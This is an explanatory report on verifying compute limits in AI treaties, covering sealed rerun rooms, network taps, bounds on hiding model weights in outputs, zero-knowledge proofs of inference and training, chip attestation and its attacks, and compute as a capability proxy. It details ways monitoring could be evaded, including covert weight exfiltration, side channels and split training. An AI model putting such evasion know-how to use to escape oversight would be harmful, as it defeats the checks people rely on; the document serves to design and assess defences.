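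No party has to trust a chip that a rival made. Cankaya considers such trust close to impossible. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits or altering its layout. Inspectors would struggle to find such a change even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers had the same trouble with information barriers, which are much simpler than AI chips.

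Cankaya's inspector would still need AI chips powerful enough to run a large model, and might not trust those either. The solution is to give each party a very simple computer that manages a fast but untrusted one. The simple computer sends the inputs to the fast one but withholds the result that the host recorded. A corrupted chip therefore can't copy that result and has to do the calculation. The simple computer then compares the two results.

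| Arrangement | Who supplies the machine | What keeps the weights in | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | A commercial chip maker | Security features in the chip | The chip maker is dishonest, or an attacker breaks the chip |
| ICML paper, first option | The host | The host's own control of the machine | The host runs a different program from the one it declared |
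| ICML paper, second option | The inspector | An enclosure that the host controls | The machine finds a way to send secrets out |
| Cankaya | Host, inspector and a third party | No result leaves unless all three match | All three share a flaw, or an honest machine fails |

Cankaya's design still has a small leak: a machine can block the result by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which can reveal one bit of information to the inspector. Cankaya suggests agreeing on how many faults to allow before the host may suspect an attack. The leak is far too small for stealing a trillion weights, but even a single bit might be valuable if it answers a well-chosen question.

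### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

Rerunning declared work does not reveal work that the host never declared. Inspectors could compare the declared jobs with the hours the chips were active, but Baker and colleagues warn that a host could inflate its declarations to account for the hours spent on undeclared work. It could claim to have run a job more often than it did, or declare a job whose answers it could predict without doing all the work. They think the hardest trick to catch is declaring code that contains useless calculations the host never ran.

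Another approach is to record everything that enters and leaves the chips. A secret training run is of little use if its owner can't get the results out. American inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory relied on similar logic.

In Cankaya's design, the host divides its chips into sealed groups, each with one monitored connection to the outside. For inference, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips. A splitter made of fused glass fibre copies the light passing through the connection to a recorder (or network tap) that the inspector trusts. The recorder cuts the data into slices, hashes each one and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The host keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a list explaining what each slice contains.

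Taps like these are already common, but they lack the protections a treaty would need. The company that runs the Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly to comply with rules on keeping evidence.

A foreign recorder that handles all of a laboratory's traffic is a risk to the host. Another splitter therefore gives the host a copy of everything the recorder sends. The host computes the same hashes from its own data, and any difference would reveal that the recorder had added something. The recorder might also signal by changing the colour or timing of its light. To prevent this, the host's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and forwards it at times the host chooses. The inspector's device then gets a copy of what the host forwarded, to check that the host didn't change the hashes. This gives the host most of what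 Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The only parts that both sides have to inspect are simple optical components that do no computing.

The inspector can later name any slice and challenge the host to explain it. The host puts the original data into the sealed room, where the machines confirm that it matches the hash. A host that can't produce matching data fails the inspection. The machines then rerun the declared calculation to see whether it gives the recorded output, and check that the agreement allows that calculation. If the inspector waits a year before issuing the challenge, it can use better analysis software than the host expected when making the record.

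Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that combines the recorder with equipment for removing hidden signals from network traffic. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a fairly small amount for parts. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note updated in April 2026, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps at a data centre's outer edge is less than 0.01% of the cost of the site.

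Links between chips inside the building are much harder to tap because they carry far more data, so network taps are better for checking inference than training. A customer's question and its answer are short, and one small group of chips can handle both. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips exchange updates continually, so the inspector would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed group or record a random sample of the internal traffic. In an agreement on training, it would therefore be easier to use the taps at sites the host declares for inference only, to show that nothing else came out of them. Inspectors would rely more on snapshots and reruns at declared training sites.

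Cankaya argues that totals, such as the compute used for training, would not be enough to catch secret AI development, and wants evidence that can identify every calculation. That standard makes sense for the rules he has in mind, which include bans on certain uses of AI, but an agreement that only covers runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could work with less detailed evidence. The extra records would also require the host to keep its customers' conversations for as long as the inspector might ask about them. Baker and colleagues list this storage as a confidentiality problem, although they think there are several ways to reduce it.

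### How much information can leave unexplained

The ICML paper uses this to set a limit on how much a host could smuggle out. Its recorder, called an interlock, stores commitments to the encrypted traffic of isolated chips. The inspector periodically picks an output at random, and the host must show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for a hidden message.

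Suppose the rerun gives probability *p* to the token that actually left the building. The unexplained information in that token is

−log₂ *p* bits

If the rerun assigns the token a probability *p* of 1, the token carries no unexplained information. If the rerun assigns two tokens a probability of ½ each, the host could have used the choice between them to send one bit.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an output may look unlikely even when the host has honestly reported how it was produced. The host can solve this by committing in advance to the random numbers it uses, so that the rerun makes the same choices. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from rounding.

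If the rerun gives the actual token a 99% probability, the unexplained information is −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits. Suppose that is the average at a site that produces a million tokens a second. The host could then send out at most 14,500 hidden bits per second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 14,500 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁸ seconds

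or about 17 years. Without any check, the same site could do it in less than a week. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, a single token can carry at most about 17.5 bits.

| Average unexplained information per token | Hidden bits per second | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 bits (no check) | 17,500,000 | 5 days |
| 1 bit | 1,000,000 | 3 months |
| 0.0145 bits | 14,500 | 17 years |
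| 0.0014 bits | 1,400 | about 180 years |

When 99% of an output's tokens match the rerun, the unexplained information averages as little as 0.0145 bits per token only if the mismatches are ones that rounding could plausibly cause, such as a choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. If the other 1% could be any token at all, the host could send information through both which tokens it changed and what it changed them to. The average would then be about 0.26 bits per token, and sending a terabyte would take only a year.

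*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, addresses this problem for a model's owner, who wants to stop an attacker who has taken over the company's servers from hiding the weights in ordinary answers. The researchers measured how much honest reruns vary and flagged tokens that varied more. The threshold for flagging a token limits how much it can leak, and they found that this could cut the feasible rate of leakage at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut from 17.5 bits per token leaves 0.175 bits, enough to send a terabyte in about a year and a half at a million tokens a second. The 17-year figure therefore assumes that reruns match the original output considerably more closely than a hundredfold cut requires, perhaps through the kind of exact replay that Cankaya has demonstrated on a small model.

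Checking a random sample of outputs, rather than all of them, adds little to the leak. If 10,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of outputs are false. Even if every token in those false outputs carried 17.5 hidden bits, the average leak over all outputs would rise by about 0.005 bits per token.

A host could train a secret model and leave it in the building, but using it there would be risky because its answers would have to pass the recorder, and rerunning a permitted model would not reproduce them. The limit of 14,500 bits per second is much weaker against small results. It would still let a host send out about 157 megabytes a day, which is enough for a great deal of text and code. A host that secretly tested which of two training methods works better could send out the answer in a fraction of a second. The method therefore enforces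 a limit on large models better than it would enforce a ban on AI research.

### Prototypes in 2026

The ICML paper includes a plan for a prototype, and engineers have begun to test some of the parts. The hardware company Amodo Design says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system compares outputs using DiFR, a statistical method that allows for rounding differences. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

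The testbed is the better of the two for judging whether a treaty could rely on the method, since a system that works when everyone cooperates may fail against a government trying to evade it. But a single rack is a small-scale test, since even Cankaya's smallest sealed group would have a few hundred chips, and a frontier training site has hundreds of thousands.

Amodo Design has also tested ways to prove that a machine's memory is empty. The inspector fills the memory with random data, which would overwrite any secret model, and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns every piece quickly has no room left for anything else. *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's GB200 systems takes about 24 hours, mostly because writing to its disks is slow. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes.

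### Hidden partners, heavy inputs and leaking walls

A host could divide a training run between a monitored site and a hidden one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts take a lot of computing and look much like ordinary inference, so a monitored site could make them while a smaller hidden site used the results to update the weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes this kind of evasion as probably feasible, because existing verification prototypes are not strict enough to rule it out.

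The designers' main reply is that the updated weights have to get back into the monitored site. The recorder would register them on the way in, and the rerun would fail if the site used a model that wasn't on the permitted list. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more optimistic about stricter versions of these measures, estimating that they could probably delay developers by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. The stricter versions include accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computing, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, and making reruns more exact. Wiping currently takes 43 minutes with no disks, which is far too long to repeat every few minutes.

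Honest companies also train models across several data centres, and an inspector would have trouble telling the traffic between those centres from traffic to a hidden site. A reader of Cankaya's overview suggested allowing such training only across monitored sites. The hash of anything that left one site would have to match the hash of something that arrived at another. Companies could still do large distributed runs, but every site in a run would have to use only monitored chips.

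Services that process video or operate a computer need far more input than those that answer written questions, and a host could hide new weights in that input. A strict limit on incoming data would prevent this but might make such services impossible. The inspector can challenge inputs as well as outputs, and frequent wiping would remove anything that had built up. Neither defence is ready for services with very heavy inputs, so an early agreement might have to put them on separate sites with other controls.

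A host might also bypass the recorder and send signals by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that the defences don't have to stop every bit. A few thousand bits per second are too few for training in which many chips must exchange updates at every step. Even if a host compressed an update for a trillion-weight model to one gigabyte, sending it at 14,500 bits per second would take more than six days. Filters on the power lines and deliberate radio noise could hold leaks to about that rate at much lower cost than a perfectly sealed building.

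The sealed room needs much better protection, because the inspector's own machine processes the weights and customers' data there. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from the room could matter. But the room may contain only three racks, so the two sides can guard it far more heavily than the rest of the data centre.

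## Proving facts about a model with cryptography and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room for reruns unnecessary. The host would do all the calculations on its own chips and send the inspector a file to check at home on an ordinary computer. Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. Applying zero-knowledge proofs to software also requires none of the physical adaptation that was needed for warheads.

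### From committed weights to a checked answer

Suppose the host wants to prove that a certain model gave a certain answer.

1. The host publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It states its claim: it has weights that match the commitment, and running an agreed program with those weights on the prompt *x* gives the answer *y*.
3. It runs the program, keeps the intermediate results, and uses them to compute a proof.
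4. The inspector checks the proof against the commitment, the program, *x* and *y*.

The last step takes little computation because checking arithmetic can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying grids of numbers called matrices. For example, matrix *A* might have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The host claims that their product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The inspector picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, multiplies the first column of *B* by 1 and the second by 2, and adds the columns to get 17 and 23. Weighting the columns of *A* by 17 and 23 in the same way gives 63 and 143. If *C* is correct, weighting its columns by 1 and 2 must also give 63 and 143, and it does. If the host had written 23 instead of 22, the first number would have been 65.

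Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each takes about 10¹² multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 3 × 10⁸. A false product can pass by luck, but this is very unlikely if the inspector picks numbers from a huge range.

In this example the inspector sees the matrices. A zero-knowledge proof hides them with random numbers. To hide the number 7, the host can pick a random slope, say 4, and commit to the line 7 + 4*z*. The inspector may ask for the line's height at one point other than zero. At *z* = 3 the height is 19, which fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 4, but also a secret of 1 with a slope of 6, or 10 with a slope of 3. The inspector therefore learns nothing about the secret. A second point would reveal the secret, because two points determine a line.

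Real proofs replace the line with much longer formulas that encode the whole calculation. A single false intermediate result changes a formula's values at almost every point, so a few random checks are very likely to expose it.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that makes such proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that the proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

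The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta has published. It is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the model, about 16 billion weights. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second when handling 24 requests at once. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

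Making a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. The baseline is processing existing text, which takes less GPU time per token than writing new text, so the ratio should be lower for a chatbot that writes long answers. Even so, a company that proved every answer would need many times more chips.

An inspector would not need proof of every answer, though. The host could commit to its records first, and the inspector could then pick 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each. One H100 could prove them in about 47 minutes, and the inspector could check the proofs in about an hour and a half. With this sampling, computing time is no longer the main obstacle to using FlashProve in an agreement.

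A bigger limitation is how little each proof covers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token per request, the one the model scores highest after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which chatbots normally use to choose their words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as if it were complete.

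### Why 192 ordinary replies failed to match

Proof systems like FlashProve use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at 12. This arithmetic avoids the small differences between reruns, but AI chips normally use floating-point numbers. FlashProve therefore proves the output of an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, which differs slightly from the version a company would normally run.

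Wrapping gives a host a way to cheat. If numbers wrap around at 7, then 3 × 5 = 15 becomes 1, and the host could claim that the product really was 1. Solberg's system prevents this by also proving that the numbers stay too small to wrap.

Anthropic's researchers compared the integer model with 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position. The researchers scored these replies but did not run the full proof on them. The mismatch came from the difference between the two ways of running the model and does not suggest that anybody had swapped it.

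The result is less surprising than it sounds. In tests that Solberg cites, the integer model's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If each token in a 100-token reply has an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the chance that all of them match is 0.932¹⁰⁰, about 0.09%. The rate of differences may be lower for text the model wrote itself, but it would have to be much lower for long replies to match regularly.

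An inspector therefore can't demand exact proofs of an ordinary chatbot service's past logs. A looser check that allows some deviations would accept honest replies, but Ticong notes that it could also accept replies that came from somewhere else. The host could avoid the problem by serving the integer model to its customers from the start. Solberg's system, Sable, works this way, and also proves random word choices and where a reply stops.

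| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 seconds on one core |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
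| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Solberg also measured the loss of quality. For two of the models, the integer version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A company might accept that loss in exchange for an agreement.

The startup Attestable announced a third system in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system is also limited to about 16,000 tokens and converts the matrix multiplications to integer arithmetic. Attestable has not published its code.

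### What stays hidden

FlashProve hides the weights and the intermediate results but reveals the architecture, because the inspector has to know which program the host claims to have run. The inspector also needs the prompt and the reply. Under an agreement between states, these could be a customer's private conversation. The time the host takes to make a proof might also leak something about the weights, a risk Anthropic has left for later work.

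A commitment can also be used only a limited number of times, presumably for the same reason that the line in the example can safely reveal only one point. FlashProve's commitment covers about 16 million requests, and then the host has to spend another 39 minutes making a new one. Solberg calculates that a system without this protection would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, which is why Sable as built suits only models whose weights are already public.

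A fault in the inspector's checking program could let a false proof through, while a fault in the host's proving program could expose the host's model weights. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The Lean proofs cover the protocol and a slow reference checker, but not the fast checker or the proving program, so a host would want to examine the proving program closely before running it on its best model.

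The inspector also needs to know which model the commitment represents. Ticong advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party other than the service they are checking. Under an agreement, that party could be an evaluator who has tested the model, and later proofs would show that the host was still using the tested model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable with current methods.

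### A blueprint for proving training

FlashProve proves inference, not training, so its proofs would look the same whether the weights took 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train. To check a limit on training compute with such proofs, the host would have to prove the training steps that produced the weights.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged such proofs impractical for the largest models. They reported an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, a cluster that trained a model in 90 days would need more than 120,000 years to prove it had done so. They also expected that the host would have to reveal the model's architecture.

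In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimated that their own design would add only about 2–10% to the cost of training. The main reason for the enormous difference is that the host would prove small random samples of the calculation instead of all of it:

1. Before training, the host commits to the architecture, the data, the starting weights and the most compute it will use.
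2. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and monitoring devices hash the traffic between servers.
3. The inspector picks a step and some of the numbers in it at random.
4. The host reruns that step on its own chips. It then proves that the chosen numbers follow from the committed model and data, and that they match the earlier hashes.

Without the network hashes, the host could invent a consistent history of a run that never happened, because it makes all the other records itself.

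The proof checks the floating-point arithmetic the chips did, including the rounding, so the host doesn't have to train an integer model, but the host must make the training exactly repeatable. The architecture can stay private because the inspector sees only a hash of it, although the inspector could still work out the model's rough size and its number of layers (stages of calculation).

For an agreement like Daley's, the most useful part is a running total. If *F*(*t*) is the compute used up to step *t*, each proof shows that

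*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + compute used in step *t*

and that *F*(*t*) is still below the promised maximum. Suppose 100,000 chips do 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in each ten-second step. The total would reach 10²⁶ after 250,000 steps, or about 29 days, and the host could not produce a valid proof for the next step.

Sampling weakens the guarantee. If 1% of the numbers in a set are false, checking 4,605 of them misses every false one less than once in 10¹⁹ tries. If only 0.01% are false, the same check misses every false one 63% of the time. Sampling would probably catch a host that substitutes a different training run, but it is much less reliable against one that makes a few well-chosen changes.

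The 2–10% estimate also rests on limited evidence. Most of it is the overhead of making training repeatable, a figure that comes from tests of a model with seven billion weights on eight chips. Larger models usually need other ways of dividing the work, and for one of these, the current repeatable settings reduce communication speed between chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to fix this but have not yet shown that it works.

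Storage is a problem, as it is for reruns. For a model with 405 billion weights, keeping the weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. If each step takes ten seconds, that covers less than 17 minutes of training. The host would have to recreate older steps from snapshots.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be the middle of 2029, if researchers make progress on thirteen open problems:

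| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proof methods | A mathematical shortcut to replace sampling; cheaper proofs of each multiplication; a proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million weights |
| Repeatable training | A fast, repeatable version of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another; proofs that work for different types of chips |
| Physical evidence | An open-design network tap that keeps up with the traffic; a way to match traffic to the numbers in the training; monitoring inside each server; telling hardware faults from cheating |
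| Wider coverage | Mixtures of experts; reinforcement learning; training across several data centres; a tool that converts ordinary training code |

Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight, so any proof of training must cover it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call proving it their highest-risk milestone and say that nobody has demonstrated such a proof at that scale. They presumably mean a proof that meets their own requirements, because they also describe VeriLoRA, an earlier system that proved backpropagation while adjusting a small set of weights added to a 13-billion-weight model. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds per step.

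Even if the blueprint worked, the limitation in the last row of the table would restrict its use. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, and reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training. An agreement that could verify only older kinds of training would push developers towards methods it couldn't verify.

The 2025 judgement still looks right for a proof of every step. Even if the computing overhead of proving training were no higher than FlashProve's for inference, proving a 90-day run on 100,000 H100s would take at least seven million H100s another 90 days. That is nearly half the world's stock of AI computing in January 2026. The blueprint gives good reason to think that sampled proofs could require a manageable amount of computing, but a government negotiating today could not rely on them.

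### What a chip signs

Confidential computing takes much less computation than a mathematical proof because it relies on a signature from the chip instead. Nvidia's H100 and its later data-centre chips support it, usually together with a protected area of the server's main processor. The weights are encrypted whenever they are outside the protected hardware, so the data centre's operators should be unable to read them.

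Attestation lets an outsider check this protection before trusting it. At the factory, each chip gets a secret signing key that should never leave it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the system starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The inspector then sends a random number, and the hardware signs a report containing that number and the hashes. The number prevents the host from replaying an old report. The inspector checks the certificate and compares the hashes with those of software that both sides have reviewed. The owner of the weights can do the same check and release the decryption key only if the report is correct.

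The report identifies the hardware and the software, but it shows how much training took place only if the approved software also keeps a count and signs it. With such software, the method is practical today and usually slows a large model by only a few percent.

The host can hold the decryption key for its own weights, but the manufacturer controls the chips' certificates. Anyone with the manufacturer's master key could certify an imitation chip that signs whatever its owner wants. Extracting a real chip's signing key would also let someone sign false reports that appear to come from that chip.

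In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts such keys from server processors made by Intel and AMD. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Chip makers generally don't promise to prevent this kind of physical attack, but under an arms-control agreement the party suspected of cheating would have the physical access needed to carry it out.

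Hardware-enabled guarantees would go further and make the chip enforce a rule. James Petrie and Onni Aarne described a flexible version in 2025. A separate processor would monitor the data going in and out of each AI chip, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. Both governments could examine the design and update the rules later.

For example, 100,000 chips with an allowance of 10²¹ operations each could perform at most 10²⁶ FLOP in total. At 40% utilisation, each chip would use up its allowance in about 29 days. The added processor would also have to distinguish inference from training, because otherwise answering customers' queries would use up a company's training allowance.

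Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom chips for verification to take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install. An open design would reduce dependence on a single company, but they think it would take even longer because governments would have to agree on it. AI could speed up the design, but governments would still have to manufacture the hardware and put it in every cluster.

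### China's questions for Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that the company had made less powerful to comply with American export controls. The regulator said American AI experts had said the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors and provide supporting documents. The worry about tracking had some basis, since US Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill that May to require location checks on exported AI chips.

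Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in kill switches would help hackers. The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a back door in the H20, and Beijing had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips.

It's hard to see what evidence could have settled the matter, because a buyer can test whether a chip works but can't check for every secret command that might switch it off. The functions that alarmed China are also similar to those an inspector would want. A chip that reports its location helps with an inventory, and one that stops at a set limit enforces that limit. Requiring both governments to sign every rule change would help with the official controls, but it would not rule out hidden ones.

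As an inspector, China would also have reason to distrust American data centres that attested their work with Nvidia's certificates, because the United States government might compel Nvidia to certify false reports. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's certificates for chips in China. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because the mathematics doesn't depend on who made the chip, although the blueprint for training still needs network monitors that both sides trust.

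### Valid proofs and undeclared work

Even a flawless proof of a declared training run doesn't show how the host used the rest of its chip time. Suppose a host whose chips could do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold, and proves every step. The proofs would be identical whether the other 71% of capacity sat idle, served customers or trained a second, larger model.

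A mathematical proof also isn't tied to a place or a machine. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, and chips other than those that ran the model could make them. A host could therefore make proofs for its customers' requests at a hidden site while training another model in the monitored building. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one use Anthropic suggests for regulators is confirming that hardware is serving inference. To do that, an inspector would have to connect the proofs to particular chips, for example through network taps.

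Attestation ties a report to a chip. If every registered chip had to sign a continuous log of its work, an inspector could see any gap in the log. But an inspector who received complete logs from 90,000 of 100,000 registered chips would still have to find out what the other 10,000 were doing, and an unregistered chip would not appear as a gap.

A host could also hide undeclared work inside a declared run by training a model in secret, committing to the result as its starting weights, and honestly proving everything it did from there. The running total would begin at zero even though much of the training had already been done. To prevent this, the agreement could require the host to generate the starting weights from a random number chosen with the inspector, or to show that they came from an earlier declared run and carry over that run's total.

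## What compute records cannot show, and when someone must examine the model

Even a perfect record of how much computing went into a training run would not show what the finished model can do. Inspectors would not need this information to enforce a treaty that caps the number of chips, but they would need it to enforce a ban on models that can design a virus.

### Five rules and the access each one needs

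*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sorts past arms-control measures by the stage they restrict. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to prevent access to the underlying technology. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid making and storing the weapons but do not restrict the underlying technology. New START allowed nuclear weapons but limited their number, and other rules govern only how armies use a weapon. Possible rules on AI cover a similar range, and verifying compliance with them would require very different amounts of access to the model.

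| Rule | Must the model run for inspectors? | Must they read its weights? | What else they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips | No | No | A chip register and a search for hidden sites |
| Cap on training compute | Not if chip-hours alone keep a site under the cap; otherwise a machine reruns samples or the host proves them | No | Records made during the run |
| Ban on undeclared training | Often, to confirm that work declared as something else was not training | No | An explanation for nearly all chip-hours, and a search for hidden sites |
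| Limit on dangerous capabilities | Yes | Not for a basic test | Evidence that the tested model is the one in use |
| Ban on certain military uses | Running it does not settle the matter | Not if the rule concerns what AI may control | Access to the weapon and its chain of command |

An inspector who had a model's weights would still learn about the model mainly by running it. The file would contain a trillion numbers, and mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to translate such numbers into parts people can understand, has yet to produce findings that the whole field accepts, as Help Net Security points out. Having the weights would let the inspector run the model any number of times and retrain it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. A sealed machine could allow much of this too, so few of these rules strictly require the host to hand over its weights.

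### Whether more computing still means a more capable model

The rules on chips and training are useful only if computing tracks capability. Some of the best evidence on this is in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. It records how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining and before any further training, as measured by pretraining loss. This loss is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens of a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

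GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, these losses mean the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. A later model began to resolve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

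Loss began falling much faster in 2026, although each equal drop normally takes more computing than the last. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the speedup mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI automating the work.

That explanation combines two causes with opposite consequences for a treaty. If bigger runs drove the fall, a compute threshold would have caught them, but if better methods drove it, a run below the threshold can now produce a model that once needed a run above it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that an employee of METR, a group that tests AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language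 model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years.

Capability can also rise while the pretraining loss hardly moves. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. He credits later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around when developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and reasoning tokens. These changes came within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. One index, based on a coding test that allows five attempts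 and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of task.

An agreement could count reinforcement learning as training, including the model's many attempts at each task. Computing used to produce answers is harder to deal with. Daley notes that a reasoning model can gain new abilities by thinking longer, without a new training run, and a limit on training would not cover this.

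Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, lets a developer catch up with even less compute. Suppose a model with a trillion weights generates a trillion tokens, and a model with 100 billion weights then trains on them. The first step takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second another 6 × 10²³, for a total under 3% of a 10²⁶ threshold. The student will probably not match its teacher at everything, but it may get the ability that worried the negotiators. A treaty could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, as it could for a model that starts from earlier weights. This would be hard if the host had bought the answers from another country's chatbot, because the host's own records would show only the 6 × 10²³.

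Compute works better as a sign that someone is about to reach a new level of capability than as a limit on who eventually reaches it. The first developer to reach that level still tends to need an enormous training run, while later developers can use published methods and other people's outputs. Daley defends compute for roughly this reason. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and it can produce evidence before the model is complete. He calls compute a feasible warning indicator and expects the parties would have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

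### Lowering the threshold or adding a test

The parties could lower the threshold each year to keep up with better methods, but a lower threshold is easier to evade. The cluster of 5,000 H100s that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably hide would take about two months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 19 months for 10²⁶. A tenfold reduction would therefore make the most dangerous runs practical at sites that inspectors are unlikely to find. It would also require many more ordinary companies to keep records.

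Combining compute records with model tests looks more promising. Inspectors could test models whose compute exceeds a threshold, and the results could determine what the host may do next. The threshold would then only have to be low enough to include every model that might be dangerous, since a harmless model above it would pass the test.

Pachocki has proposed something similar for companies. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. According to The Vanguard USA, his own post lists weaknesses in the idea: developers use different data, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, and reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss.

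A treaty limit on loss would also give the host a reason to make its model predict worse, which is easy to do. Inspectors would have to measure weights already tied to the training records, since the host could otherwise submit a deliberately damaged copy.

### Testing a model that stays secret

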